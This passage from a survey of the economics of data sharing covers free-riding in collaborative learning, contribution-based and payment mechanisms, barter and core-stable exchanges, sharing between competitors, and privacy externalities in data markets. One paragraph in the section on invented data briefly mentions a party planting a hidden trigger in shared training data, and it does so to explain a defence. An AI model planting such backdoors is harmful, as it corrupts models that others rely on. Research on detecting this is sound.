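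The theorem assumes that all parties want the same model and draw data from the same source, which means ρ = 1. It also assumes a constant cost per data point and diminishing returns. The assumption that ρ = 1 matters most. At ρ = 0.9, even unlimited data from B is worth only as much to A as 426 of its own readings, so A always has a reason to collect some itself. With the same 10 per cent difference in cost, A collects 615 readings and B collects 670.

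A party may also stop collecting because its partner's data is more informative. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) models parties that choose which experimental conditions to sample as well as how many samples to take. Suppose two laboratories measure a drug effect proportional to the dose, and one can test doses up to 100 mg but the other only up to 20 mg. If the noise is the same at every dose, a reading at 100 mg carries 25 times as much information about the effect as a reading at 20 mg. If readings also cost both laboratories the same, the 20 mg laboratory collects nothing in equilibrium. The paper proves that this holds in general for linear models in which one party's conditions cover the other's in this sense.

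Parties with very different data can also have much to lose from free-riding. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to two clinics. In clinic A, 98 per cent of patients have condition 1 and 2 per cent have condition 2, and in clinic B the proportions are reversed. One labelled case of a condition is enough to teach a model to recognise it. Each clinic wants 95 per cent confidence that its model's error rate is at most 1 per cent, so each needs a model that recognises both conditions. If both clinics label one case, the chance of covering both conditions is 96 per cent, so two labels in total are enough. If B labels none, A must label 149 cases to be 95 per cent sure of seeing its rare condition.

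Both outcomes are equilibria. In the one that takes more labeling, B has no reason to label anything, and A can't label fewer examples without missing its target. The clinics could avoid it by agreeing on the other equilibrium. But Procaccia and colleagues also constructed cases in which even the best equilibrium takes far more labeling than the planner's solution, by a factor that grows without limit as the error target tightens. In some cases, no equilibrium exists in which each party chooses a fixed amount. Although the clinics' data looks very different, one clinic's most common case is what the other lacks, so what matters is again how much a data point helps the other party.

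This example depends partly on the threshold, since a clinic gets nothing for falling just short of its target. Procaccia and colleagues argue that the threshold can stand in for smoother preferences, because any party stops spending resources on accuracy at some point.

### When a partner's data makes one's own more valuable

In the hospital example, B's readings can only replace A's. Data from machines in use can have the opposite effect, because a firm has more reason to own machines when they work better. In the baseline version of Tong and Manea's robot model, two identical firms install machines in two periods and sell their output at a fixed price. Data from the first period's machines raises productivity in the second.

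Tong and Manea ranked three arrangements by the firms' combined profit. Pooled data under a planner ranks highest, followed by pooled data with each firm deciding for itself, then separate data. When firms pool data but decide for themselves, they underinvest in both periods. The second-period shortfall results from the first, since the model ends before anyone can use second-period data.

Tong and Manea also give an exact test for whether pooling raises early deployment above its level with separate data. Let *x* be the number of machines each firm installs in the first period with separate data, η(*N*) the productivity that data from *N* machines makes possible, and η′ the slope of that learning curve. Let *r* be the price of output, and let *c*₂ set the cost of expanding in the second period. Pooling raises early deployment exactly when the following expression is positive:

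*r*[η(2*x*) − η(*x*) + *x*(η′(2*x*) − η′(*x*))] + (*r*²/*c*₂)[η(2*x*)η′(2*x*) − η(*x*)η′(*x*)]

The difference η(2*x*) − η(*x*) is the productivity gain from the partner's data. It makes every early machine more valuable, because the machine is still there in the second period. The remaining terms compare the value of a firm's own extra data at the pooled total with its value at the firm's own total. The data is usually worth less at the pooled total because the learning curve is flatter there.

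Suppose, for example, that productivity approaches its maximum exponentially, and that expansion in the second period is so expensive that the last bracket hardly matters. Pooling then raises early deployment if a firm learning alone would have achieved less than 63 per cent of the possible improvement, and lowers it otherwise. Pooling would therefore help early deployment of a young technology but not of a mature one.

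Tong and Manea conclude that a government should encourage pooling and subsidise adoption when the firms don't compete, but warn that a uniform subsidy for early adoption could be misdirected. Their recommendation doesn't hold when the firms sell in the same market, where pooling lowers the price both receive.

### Making access depend on contribution

Under full sharing, a party gets the same model whatever it contributes. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that weak incentives are also a concern in practice. People consulted about data sharing named them among the barriers, along with uncertainty about what contributors get in return.

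Karimireddy and colleagues propose tying the accuracy of the model a party receives to the amount of data it contributes. A party that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Each data point beyond that amount earns it an improvement worth slightly more than the point cost to collect, until it receives the model trained on everyone's data. In equilibrium, every party contributes enough to receive this full model.

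They designed this rule to draw out as much data as possible, which is not the planner's goal. With the two hospitals at ρ = 1, it makes each take 1,596 readings, while the planner would have each take 657. Each hospital's cost is then 1,900, the same as with no sharing and much higher than the 1,450 it would be with free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the rule always leaves every party exactly as well off as it would have been alone. The whole gain from cooperation goes into a more accurate model, and so to the people who use it. That may be a reasonable aim for a regulator who wants safer cars, but it gives hospitals no particular reason to join. A milder version of the threat would suit them better. If each hospital got the other's readings only by contributing 657 of its own, both would do so, at a cost of 1,364 each.

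Huang and colleagues extended the idea to parties with different data. Each party has a target number of samples, and a party that falls short gets a model trained on a random fraction of the pool. The fraction shrinks just fast enough for the lost accuracy to cancel what the party saves on each missing sample. The party also loses the information in the sample itself, so it never benefits from skipping one.

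Both rules assume the server can work out what each party would collect alone, which requires knowing that party's costs. Karimireddy and colleagues also have a version for unverifiable costs, but the server then has to give up some of the gain to get parties to report their costs honestly. In federated learning, a party could also keep one of the shared models the server sends out between rounds. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest encryption or secure hardware that hides everything but the final model.

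### Paying for the benefit

Payments between the parties can also lead them to the planner's solution. At that solution with ρ = 1, one more reading by A lowers B's cost of error by half the price of a reading. If B pays A that amount per reading, and A does the same for B, each takes the other's benefit into account, and 657 readings each becomes an equilibrium. The payments then cancel out.

Finding the right price is hard because a party that benefits has a reason to understate its benefit. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, adapted an older scheme in which every party proposes a contribution for each member and a price for each member's data. The rules prevent any party from influencing the prices it faces, and every equilibrium is the planner's solution. Each party also does at least as well as it would alone, provided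 nobody's data harms anyone else. The scheme works only if at least three parties benefit from each party's data, so two hospitals would have to negotiate instead.

Alkarmi and colleagues compared this with payments based on the *Shapley value*, a common way to divide the gains from cooperation. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when the parties join one at a time, over all possible orders of joining. These payments lead to too much data collection. In some orders the party joins early, when there is little data and each point is worth a lot, so it gets paid for value it would have created in a smaller group. The two hospitals at ρ = 1 would take 1,029 readings each under such payments, at a cost of 1,492. Free-riding would leave them slightly better off. When the parties' data differs, a party may do worse than it would alone, although its data helps the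 others.

| Arrangement at ρ = 1, equal costs | Readings each | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 900 | 1,900 |
| Full sharing | 450 | 1,450 |
| Accuracy tied to contribution, to draw the most data | 1,596 | 1,900 |
| Shapley payments | 1,029 | 1,492 |
| Payment equal to the other party's benefit | 657 | 1,364 |
| One-for-one exchange, best equilibrium | 657 | 1,364 |

Procaccia and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism for parties with accuracy targets, in which a coordinator calculates how much data each party should collect and reimburses the cost. A party then gains nothing by misdescribing its data. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but they give a fast method whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The mechanism requires someone to fund the payments and a coordinator who can enforce the quotas.

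### Exchanging data one for one

Because laws and research ethics often rule out selling patient records, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) studied barter in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*. Each pair of parties swaps equal numbers of data points, up to the number the smaller contributor has collected. For example, a hospital with 300 readings and a partner with 1,000 would each give the other 300.

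This changes the incentive of whichever party has less. Each reading it collects brings it another from its partner, so it values the reading twice as much. In the example, a hospital with fewer readings than its partner keeps collecting until it has 657, the planner's number. Once it has drawn level, collecting more brings no extra readings from its partner, which has no more to share. Any equal amount from 450 to 657 readings is therefore an equilibrium. The rule makes the planner's solution possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two cautious hospitals could stay at 450.

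Hakim and colleagues showed that one equilibrium is always the best for every party, and that no other outcome, equilibrium or not, would make one party better off without hurting another. They also gave a fast procedure for finding it, which identifies the party least willing to collect, fixes that party's amount, and repeats the search among the rest. The rule still works well when costs differ. If A's readings cost 10 per cent more than B's, both hospitals take 624 readings in the best equilibrium, whereas full sharing would leave B to take all the readings.

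To recommend that equilibrium, a coordinator has to ask the parties about their costs and benefits. They have no reason to lie if the coordinator can enforce its recommendation, or at least shut out anyone who contributes less and give no credit for contributing more. Without enforcement, a party could understate its willingness to collect data, lead others to collect more, and then collect more than it had said. The model also assumes that everyone samples from the same source. At ρ = 0.9, the hospitals could still swap equal numbers of readings, but each would find the other's readings less valuable than its own.

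The planner's solution can be unfair when costs differ. If B's readings cost very slightly less, the lowest-cost plan is for B to take all 1,314. B's cost would then be 2,021, more than the 1,900 it would incur alone, so it would leave. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, therefore use as their benchmark the lowest-cost plan that leaves nobody worse off than alone. Their scheme, which uses no money and also guards against invented data, can cost more than this benchmark by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of parties. They proved that no scheme can do better in the worst case.

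Part of the extra cost arises because the coordinator can verify one party's data only against other parties' samples of the same quantity, so some parties must collect data that a cheaper source could have supplied.

### Groups that hold together

When more than two parties exchange data, some might do better by leaving and exchanging data among themselves. Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, call an exchange *core-stable* if no group could leave and make all its members better off. They proved that a core-stable exchange always exists if extra data brings each party diminishing returns and each additional record is at least as burdensome to share as the one before. The second condition is plausible for a hospital that shares its least sensitive records first. If either condition fails, there may be no core-stable exchange,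 even among three parties.

Finding a stable exchange is hard in theory, and no known method is fast in every case. But in Song and colleagues' simulations, the number of steps their algorithm took grew only linearly with the number of parties.

The parties in this model already have their data, and their only cost is sharing it. Core stability can therefore determine who exchanges data with whom, but it doesn't address underinvestment in data collection. Each party also trains on its partners' records without receiving them, so a hospital can't resell one partner's data to another. Competitors could count lost customers as part of the cost of sharing, but *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* addresses that loss more directly, with contracts that equalise the competitors' gains.

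### Guarding against invented data

Any rule that rewards quantity gives parties a reason to pad their contributions with copied or fabricated data. If hospital A must supply 657 readings to get hospital B's, it could collect 100 and make up the rest.

One defence is to compare each party's data with everyone else's. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the operator draws a random test value from the other parties' data, finds what share of their remaining data lies below it, and predicts that share from the party's own submission. The party's reward shrinks as the squared gap between the predicted and actual shares grows. Honest data gives the best prediction on average, and more of it improves the prediction, so a party gains from collecting more data and loses by faking it.

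A version of the new method for text and images first turns each item into several hundred numbers with an existing neural network. In a test of this version, one party doubled its set of 500 questions by adding fakes written by a small language model. Its average penalty was 0.0011, compared with 0.0003 for honest data. Standard statistical tests also caught these fakes. But in a simulation with yes-or-no data, each of the three standard tests rewarded at least one way of inventing data, while the new method rewarded none of them.

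The method needs at least three parties, and the guarantee holds only if the others are honest. More seriously, it assumes everyone samples from the same source. A hospital whose patients really are different would appear to be cheating, although its data might be the most useful to the group. The proof also assumes that a party knows nothing beyond its own data and the shared starting beliefs. A party with a strong language model knows much more, and the fakes in the test came from a model with only about a billion parameters.

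The alternative is to keep some data secret. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) have a trusted mediator score each submission against a hidden validation set. The score is how much training on the submission raises the probability that a model assigns to the hidden data. Copying records lowers the expected score because it makes the model overconfident. Parties also can't tailor their data to the validation set, since they don't know what it contains. The mediator then bases each party's reward on the average improvement it brings to groups of the others, so data that duplicates someone else's earns less. Sim and colleagues proved that honest submission remains the best choice after this adjustment, as long as the others are honest too.

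They rejected plain accuracy as the score because it wasn't safe. A party could plant a hidden trigger in its data that changes the model without changing its most likely answer on any validation case. Their own score avoids this problem, but only for models that assign explicit probabilities to their parameters, and all parties must agree on the model in advance. The mediator must also prevent a party from submitting under several names, and it needs a validation set that represents the task. A group that is sharing data because nobody has enough may lack such a set.

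## Game theory: sharing data with a competitor

Two hotel-booking sites compete for the same customers, unlike the hospitals in the earlier examples. Each trains a model to predict which hotel a visitor will book. Their visitors are similar, so ρ is close to 1. Each site must weigh the accuracy it would gain by exchanging data against the customers it would lose.

### A contract that leaves market shares unchanged

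In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau treat a firm's profit as its chance of making a sale to a new customer. This is its market share (the chance that the customer visits the firm) times its precision (the chance that a visitor accepts what the firm offers). Precision, *P*, rises with the amount of training data, and customers favour precise firms. With two firms and nobody else in the market, firm 1's share is

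*P*₁ʳ / (*P*₁ʳ + *P*₂ʳ)

where *r* measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision.

As an example, let *r* = 1 and let a firm with *N* data points have precision *N*/(*N* + 1,000). One firm has 3,000 points and the other 1,000. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.5, so they get 60 and 40 per cent of customers and profits of 0.45 and 0.20. If they pool everything, each has 4,000 points, a precision of 0.8 and half the customers, so each makes 0.40. Their combined profit rises from 0.65 to 0.80. In this model full sharing always gives the highest combined profit. But the larger firm refuses to share because its own profit would fall, since its precision would rise by only 0.05 while its market share would fall by ten percentage points.

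Firms also forgo profit when they share nothing. If every firm's precision rises by the same percentage, market shares stay the same and every firm's profit goes up. Colin-Mourre and his co-authors proved that whenever no firm ends up with all the data, some other exchange would make every firm better off.

Their *equal-gain contract* is the extreme case of this idea. The larger firm receives all of the smaller firm's data, which raises its precision from 0.75 to 0.8, a 6.7 per cent rise. The smaller firm receives just enough data for the same percentage rise, from 0.5 to 0.533. It needs 1,143 points in total for that, so it gets about 143 of the larger firm's 3,000. The market still splits 60 to 40, and both profits rise by 6.7 per cent.

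| Arrangement | Points held, larger / smaller firm | Profit, larger firm | Profit, smaller firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3,000 / 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Full sharing | 4,000 / 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Equal-gain contract | 4,000 / 1,143 | 0.480 | 0.213 |
| Most the larger firm would give for all the smaller firm's data | 4,000 / 1,647 | 0.450 | 0.272 |

Both firms would also accept deals other than the equal-gain contract. Once the larger firm has all the data, both do better than with no sharing if the smaller firm receives between 51 and 647 points. The smaller firm would prefer 647. The argument for equal gains is that a firm may reject a deal that doubles its rivals' sales and raises its own by a tenth. Full sharing costs the larger firm 0.05 and brings the smaller one 0.20, so a payment from the smaller firm between those amounts would make both willing to pool everything.

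The amounts exchanged under the contract don't depend on *r*, so firms that disagree about how fickle customers are can still agree on how much data to swap. Firms also have no reason to understate their data, provided that extra data brings diminishing returns. If the larger firm in the example declares only 2,000 of its points, it seems to gain more from the exchange than it really does, so the contract gives the smaller firm 286 points instead of 143, and the larger firm's profit falls from 0.480 to 0.470. If the smaller firm declares only 500 points, it receives only 28 in return and loses nearly all of its gain. Overstating is harder to rule out. A firm must hand over whatever it declares, but it could make up records, so the group would need checks like those that Clinton and colleagues designed.

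The three researchers estimated the gains using booking records from the travel site Expedia. They trained models on up to 20,000 bookings to predict which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer had booked, and used the models' accuracy as the measure of precision. They then divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms. The contract raised profits by 8 per cent with two very unequal firms and an easy task, in which the right group only had to be among the model's top five guesses. It raised them by up to 68 per cent with several similar firms and a hard task, in which the top guess had to be right. This pattern arises because the contract raises every firm's profit by the same percentage as the largest firm's precision, which grows little if that firm already has most of the data.

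The measured learning curves did not show diminishing returns everywhere, so the proof about honest reporting did not strictly apply. Even so, a single firm could gain at most 0.04 per cent by understating its data, and two firms doing so at once could gain at most 1.4 per cent. The way customers chose between firms was assumed rather than measured.

The model also assumes that all the data comes from one distribution, so a rival's data point is worth as much as one's own. The hotel test met this condition because the imaginary firms drew their bookings at random from one site. Real rivals' data would be worth less to each other. If each of a rival's points were worth half of one's own, the same swap of 1,000 points for 143 would still raise the larger firm's profit by 3.8 per cent and the smaller firm's by 3.3 per cent. But if the smaller firm's data were useless to the larger one, while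 the larger firm's data kept its full value, the larger firm's profit would fall by 2.6 per cent and the smaller firm's would rise by 11 per cent. Real firms would therefore do better to write the contract in effective samples, which account for how useful the data is to the recipient, than in data points.

### How similar the products are

The booking sites in that model compete only on accuracy. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, added prices and let the firms' products differ. If firm *i* sells *q*ᵢ units and its rival sells *q*ⱼ, firm *i* can charge

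1 − *q*ᵢ − γ*q*ⱼ

where γ is the similarity of the two products. At γ = 0 each firm has a market to itself, and near 1 customers treat the products as interchangeable. Data lowers a firm's costs, as when a taxi company learns to schedule its drivers better. With *n* data points the cost per unit is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where a lower β means a harder learning task, on which additional data continues to help for longer. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the two share everything or nothing.

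The smaller firm always gains from sharing. The larger firm gains only if

(rival's cost saving from pooling) / (own cost saving from pooling) < 2/γ

When β = 1, the ratio on the left is the square of the ratio of the two firms' data. If a firm has three times as much data as its rival, the rival therefore saves nine times as much as the firm does, and the firm agrees to share only if γ is below 2/9. The table gives the highest similarity at which a firm with 3,000 points would share.

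| Rival's data points | Easier task (β = 1) | Harder task (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | any |

Sharing is more attractive when the task is hard, because extra data still improves the larger firm's model. It is less attractive when firms compete by setting prices, because that competition is fiercer. In that case, the right-hand side of the test becomes (2 − γ²)/γ, and as the products become interchangeable, the larger firm won't share with any smaller rival.

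When firms can share part of their data, the result looks much like the equal-gain contract. Tsoy and Konstantinov used a standard bargaining model, in which the firms choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. The smaller firm shares all its data, and the larger one shares some of its own. With 3,000 and 1,000 points and β = 1, the smaller firm receives about 116 points under their formula if the products are nearly interchangeable and about 215 if γ = 0.5. The formula is an approximation for cases where data saves little compared with the profit margin. Still, two models with very different customers produce similar deals, which suggests that the larger firm's refusal is mostly due to the all-or-nothing choice.

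In an extension, the right answers differ between the two firms, so ρ is below 1. Each firm then saves less by pooling, but both savings shrink by the same percentage, so the test doesn't change and the larger firm is no more or less willing to share. A firm therefore wants a partner with a high ρ and a low γ. For a taxi company, that could be another taxi company with similar traffic in a different city. Firms in the same market tend to have both a high ρ and a high γ.

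Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, use the same demand formula, with firms that set prices and train a joint model. Data raises the quality of the firms' products instead of lowering their costs, but the condition for sharing is the same. They also ask whether the smaller firm could pay the larger one to join. Suppose quality rises with the square root of the amount of data, the larger firm has 30 units of data and the smaller one 10, and their starting qualities are 20 and 15. The larger firm then joins without payment if γ is below 0.48, and joins if the smaller firm pays it when γ is between 0.48 and about 0.78. Above about 0.78, no payment works because joint training lowers the firms' combined profit. It makes their products more equal in quality, which forces prices down and benefits customers.

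Meng and colleagues also found that once the firms agree to train together, each contributes all of its data. This result assumes that a firm cannot train on data it withholds from the joint model. Usually it could, by training the finished joint model further on its own records. Contributing data would then help only the rival, and each firm would free-ride by contributing as little as it could.

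### Whether better predictions enlarge the market

Under the equal-gain contract, a firm with more accurate predictions makes sales that nobody would otherwise have made. If better predictions only moved a fixed amount of money between firms, the leading firm could only lose by helping its rival. In a variant of Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, customers spend a fixed sum on the two firms' products, so profits depend only on the firms' relative costs, and the firm with more data never agrees to pool data.

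*Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies two lenders that each have a model predicting whether an applicant will repay. If both offer a loan, they split the gain or loss. When a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, the lenders' combined profit depends only on the more accurate model, so sharing predictions doesn't change it. Any gain to the less accurate lender comes out of the other's profit, so the more accurate lender won't share.

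With other costs, the lenders may agree to share. If their models are equally accurate, both gain by sharing their predictions on past loans and on new applicants, because a prediction that both models make is stronger evidence than a prediction from one. If one model is more accurate, the lenders may share only predictions on past loans, which show how often the models agree. If they nearly always agree, the weaker lender learns that most of the good borrowers it would approve will also have an offer from the stronger one. It may then do best to leave the market, which benefits the stronger lender. If the models often disagree, both keep lending. In a simulation with real loan records, sharing nothing, sharing past predictions and sharing everything were each the best contract for some settings.

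Tong and Manea's example of robot firms shows how equal firms can lose by pooling data when they sell in the same market. Suppose two firms each have ten machines, which make 10 units each with separate data and 12 with pooled data. Pooling raises total output from 200 to 240 units. If the price falls from $10 to $9, the firms' combined revenue rises from $2,000 to $2,160, and they pool. If it falls to $8, revenue drops to $1,920, and they don't. In general, when the firms cannot add machines, pooling pays if demand is *elastic* over this range of output, meaning that a small price cut greatly increases sales.

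Tong and Manea conclude that a law requiring firms to share data is least likely to be beneficial for necessities, where demand is usually inelastic. That is true for the firms, but the welfare measure in their model counts only the firms' profits. With a fixed number of machines, the extra output costs nothing to produce, so buyers gain more from the lower price than the firms lose. A government that counted both might find such a law most useful in the markets where firms would never pool data voluntarily.

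### Groups of three or more

With more than two firms, a data-sharing deal is stable only if no group of firms could gain by leaving to make a deal of its own. Tang and colleagues apply this test, called core stability, to firms that compete for market share. They assume that if a group left, the remaining firms would pool all their data.

If all customers go to the most accurate firm, there is always a stable exchange. In the earlier example of three equal firms, the first two to pool their data can each keep half the market by shutting out the third. The third firm can offer one of them its data, but it gets no customers unless it becomes as accurate as its new partner. The two would then split the market evenly, leaving the partner no better off.

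If customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, this stability disappears. The excluded firm can offer one of the partners all of its data in return for a small part of theirs. The partner that accepts becomes the most accurate firm and wins more than half of the market, while the excluded firm gains a few customers where it would otherwise have none. The abandoned partner can then make a similar offer, and so on. Tang and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of this kind with at least three equal firms, no exchange is stable. Full pooling is fairly close to stable when there are many firms. If market share is proportional to accuracy, no group could leave and raise every member's share by more than about 21 per cent.

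These firms care only about market share. If they also profit from accuracy, as the booking sites do, full pooling can be stable. Suppose three firms have 1,000 points each and the same precision formula as before. Pooling everything gives each a precision of 0.75, a third of the market and a profit of 0.25. If two leave and pool only with each other, each gets 36 per cent of the market, but their precision falls to 0.67 and their profit to 0.24, so they are better off staying.

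Tang and colleagues propose that the members of a group split their revenue equally, so that no firm that is doing well would leave for a weaker partner. But competition authorities might well see rivals who split revenue as a cartel.

Having more competitors doesn't always make sharing less attractive. When Tong and Manea solved their model numerically for growing numbers of firms, the gain from pooling rose slightly in an elastic market, shrank gradually in a maturing one, and was always negative in a market where extra output made the price collapse. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations with three to five firms, sharing groups were smaller on average when products were more similar and the task was easier.

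### Helping a rival in order to soften competition

So far, the firm with less data has been more willing to share because it gets more data back. In *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues (2024) found a case in which a small firm gives its data to a larger rival and asks for nothing in return. A generalist, such as a search company, enters the market of a specialist, such as a smartwatch maker. Data from watches also improves the generalist's search engine. The specialist decides whether to share its data, then both firms decide how much to invest in quality, and then how much to sell.

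Sharing data raises both firms' profits because it leads the generalist to invest less in its own watches. Once the generalist receives data on every watch the specialist sells, each customer it takes from the specialist reduces the data that reaches its search engine. It therefore invests less and sells fewer watches, while the specialist invests and sells more. The specialist would even pay a modest amount to have its data accepted. If investment were fixed, sharing would hurt the specialist, because the data strengthens the generalist in both markets. Before the generalist entered the watch market, the specialist had nothing to gain by sharing, so entering the market can itself be a way of obtaining data.

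Sharing data with a competitor can leave customers worse off. In the journal version of *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, sharing reduces total sales of watches, which hurts watch buyers. The generalist's customers in its home market are also worse off if data from one market is very valuable in the other. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found that customers always gain when rivals choose to train together. In their model, data is the only way to improve a product, whereas in the first paper's model, data replaces investment that the generalist would otherwise have made in the specialist's market.

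The result holds when firms set prices, when the specialist can share any fraction of its data, and when it faces two generalists. But it depends on the specialist sending data continually, in proportion to its sales. A generalist that received one large dataset at the start would have no reason to care about the specialist's later sales. Bhargava and colleagues also warn that in the long run the data may help the generalist drive the specialist out of the market.

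Their example from practice is Mobvoi, whose TicWatch competes with Google's watches and whose customers must share their data with Google. Mobvoi gets to use Google's servers, so the case doesn't show that Mobvoi shares data to soften competition.

### Too much or too little investment

Business stealing, the profit a firm takes from its rivals, can also reverse the usual prediction of underinvestment. Suppose an AI laboratory could improve its model and earn $100 million more, of which $60 million is profit that rivals would lose. Customers would also get benefits worth $80 million beyond what they pay. If the improvement costs $110 million, the laboratory won't make it, although everyone together would be $10 million better off. If instead customers' benefit beyond what they pay is only $40 million and the improvement costs $90 million, the laboratory goes ahead, and everyone together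 is $10 million worse off. Firms invest too much when business stealing exceeds customers' benefit beyond what they pay, and too little when it is smaller.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared business stealing with the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. They studied AI models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading model's share of revenue there halves within twelve weeks, and newer models from other companies take about four fifths of what it loses. Yet they estimate that business stealing is only three quarters as large as the benefit to buyers, which implies too little investment.

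The estimate uses the standard assumption that a new model takes customers from each existing model in proportion to that model's market share. It also assumes that the companies' strategies stay fixed. The data cover OpenRouter's buyers, who can switch models by changing one line of code, but not large companies with negotiated contracts, which switch more slowly.

Spillovers would strengthen the tendency to underinvest. If rivals can train on the improved model's outputs, they lose less than the $60 million in the example, and their own customers get better models too. The laboratory would ignore both benefits when deciding whether to spend the $110 million.

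## Economic models of data markets: prices and property rights

Data is also sold, and a price could in principle end a data externality, as the orchard owner's payment does for the bees. But a sale also affects the buyer's rivals and people who resemble the seller, who have no part in the deal. Economists broadly agree that the resulting prices are wrong, but some respected models predict too much data sharing and others too little.

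### One sale lowers the price of another person's data

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys personal records to predict what people are like. In its two-person case, with dollar amounts added here, knowing everything relevant about Ann or Ben would be worth $100 per person to the platform, and each of them would pay $120 to prevent it. Each record is a noisy measurement that, on its own, removes half of the platform's uncertainty about its owner. Ann's record is therefore worth $50 to the platform, but selling it would mean a loss of privacy that she values at $60. If Ben's record revealed nothing about her, she would keep hers, which would be efficient.

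Suppose that Ann's and Ben's characteristics have a correlation of 0.9. This is another case of task correlation, because the platform's two tasks are to predict Ann and to predict Ben. Ben's record removes ρ²/2, or 40.5 per cent, of the platform's uncertainty about Ann. If Ben sells, Ann loses $48.60 of privacy whatever she does. Her own record would then remove only another 22 per cent of the original uncertainty, so she will sell it for about $27. The same is true of Ben, so the platform gets both records for about $53, less than the $60 it would have to pay for one alone.

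In general, if each person values full privacy at *v*, the price of each record when both sell is

*v*(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

| Correlation ρ | Price of each record | Platform pays for both | Both are worth to the platform | Net loss to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $120 | $100 | no sale |
| 0.5 | $49 | $98 | $107 | $15 |
| 0.9 | $27 | $53 | $125 | $49 |
| 1 | $20 | $40 | $133 | $60 |

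At ρ = 0.9 the platform makes $72 and the two sellers together lose $97. Refusing to sell wouldn't help either of them, since Ann loses $49 whether she sells or not. The price stays above zero at ρ = 1 only because the records are noisy. If each record were exact, either one would reveal everything about both people, and the platform could get both for free.

At these prices, both refusing would also be an equilibrium, because a lone seller would give up $60 of privacy for $27. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the equilibrium it prefers, but in this example it could profit without that assumption. It could offer Ann $60, which she would accept whatever Ben did, then offer Ben $27, and still make about $39.

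Matters can get worse when people value privacy differently. Suppose Ann values her privacy at $50 and Ben values his at $300. The platform buys Ann's record for $25 and gets information worth $90.50, including $40.50 worth about Ben. Ben loses $121.50 and receives no payment. Shutting down the market would leave the three better off in total.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a data market is efficient if the data of people who place a high value on privacy are uncorrelated with everyone else's. The market can fail badly even when correlations are quite weak. In one of their examples, ten people value their privacy at slightly less than the information is worth to the platform, and ten others value theirs at more. The correlation between any two people in the same group is 0.05. If the second group values privacy at three times what the information is worth to the platform, the paper's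 condition implies that a correlation of about 0.11 between members of different groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good.

Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse. A tax tailored to each person would fix it, but no government could set one. One proposal is for a third party to transform each record before the platform sees it, removing whatever helps predict things about other people. Unlike anonymised data, the transformed record can still describe the person who sold it.

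In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) find that a monopoly platform collects too much personal data, especially sensitive information that reveals things about others, even assuming that people perfectly understand what they are agreeing to. They cite a 2009 study in which MIT students predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their Facebook friends, so a man would have gained little protection by leaving his own profile blank.

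In Choi and colleagues' model, requiring users to opt in may fail if the platform can charge less to those who agree, because users who decline pay more and still lose much of their privacy. Forbidding the discount helps, and for some kinds of data an outright ban may be needed as well. They also show that data brokers can create the problem where it didn't exist. A small website may have too little data to be worth exploiting, but a broker that buys from thousands of sites can infer a lot about people who avoid any one of them. Each site then needs to compensate its users less, and too many sites enter.

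A consent right can work if it belongs to the customer whose price is being set. In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, a firm's disclosure about one customer changes the prices quoted to similar people. Some of them gain because they would otherwise have been quoted too high a price, and others lose a low price they already had. Letting each customer veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price is better than either a ban or no rule, because those who gain will consent and those who lose will refuse.

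### Hoarding, and who owns the data

Jones and Tonetti reach the opposite conclusion about how much data is shared. In their model, every sale a firm makes produces data, as each mile driven in a Tesla does, and the data raises the productivity of any firm that has it. A firm can sell its data through an intermediary. Selling brings in revenue but makes a competitor more likely to take over the firm's market. The firm stops selling when the extra revenue no longer outweighs the added risk.

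Jones and Tonetti explain in *Consumers should own their data* that a planner doesn't care about the risk of one firm displacing another, because the product remains available and only its owner changes. The planner therefore wants much more data sharing than firms choose, and stops only where the loss of privacy outweighs the gain in productivity.

If consumers own the data, a Tesla driver can sell the same driving records to Tesla and to Waymo, another developer of self-driving cars. She loses nothing if Tesla's market position weakens, and unlike a firm, she takes her own privacy into account. She sells slightly less data than a social planner would like, because firms with market power pay too little for it.

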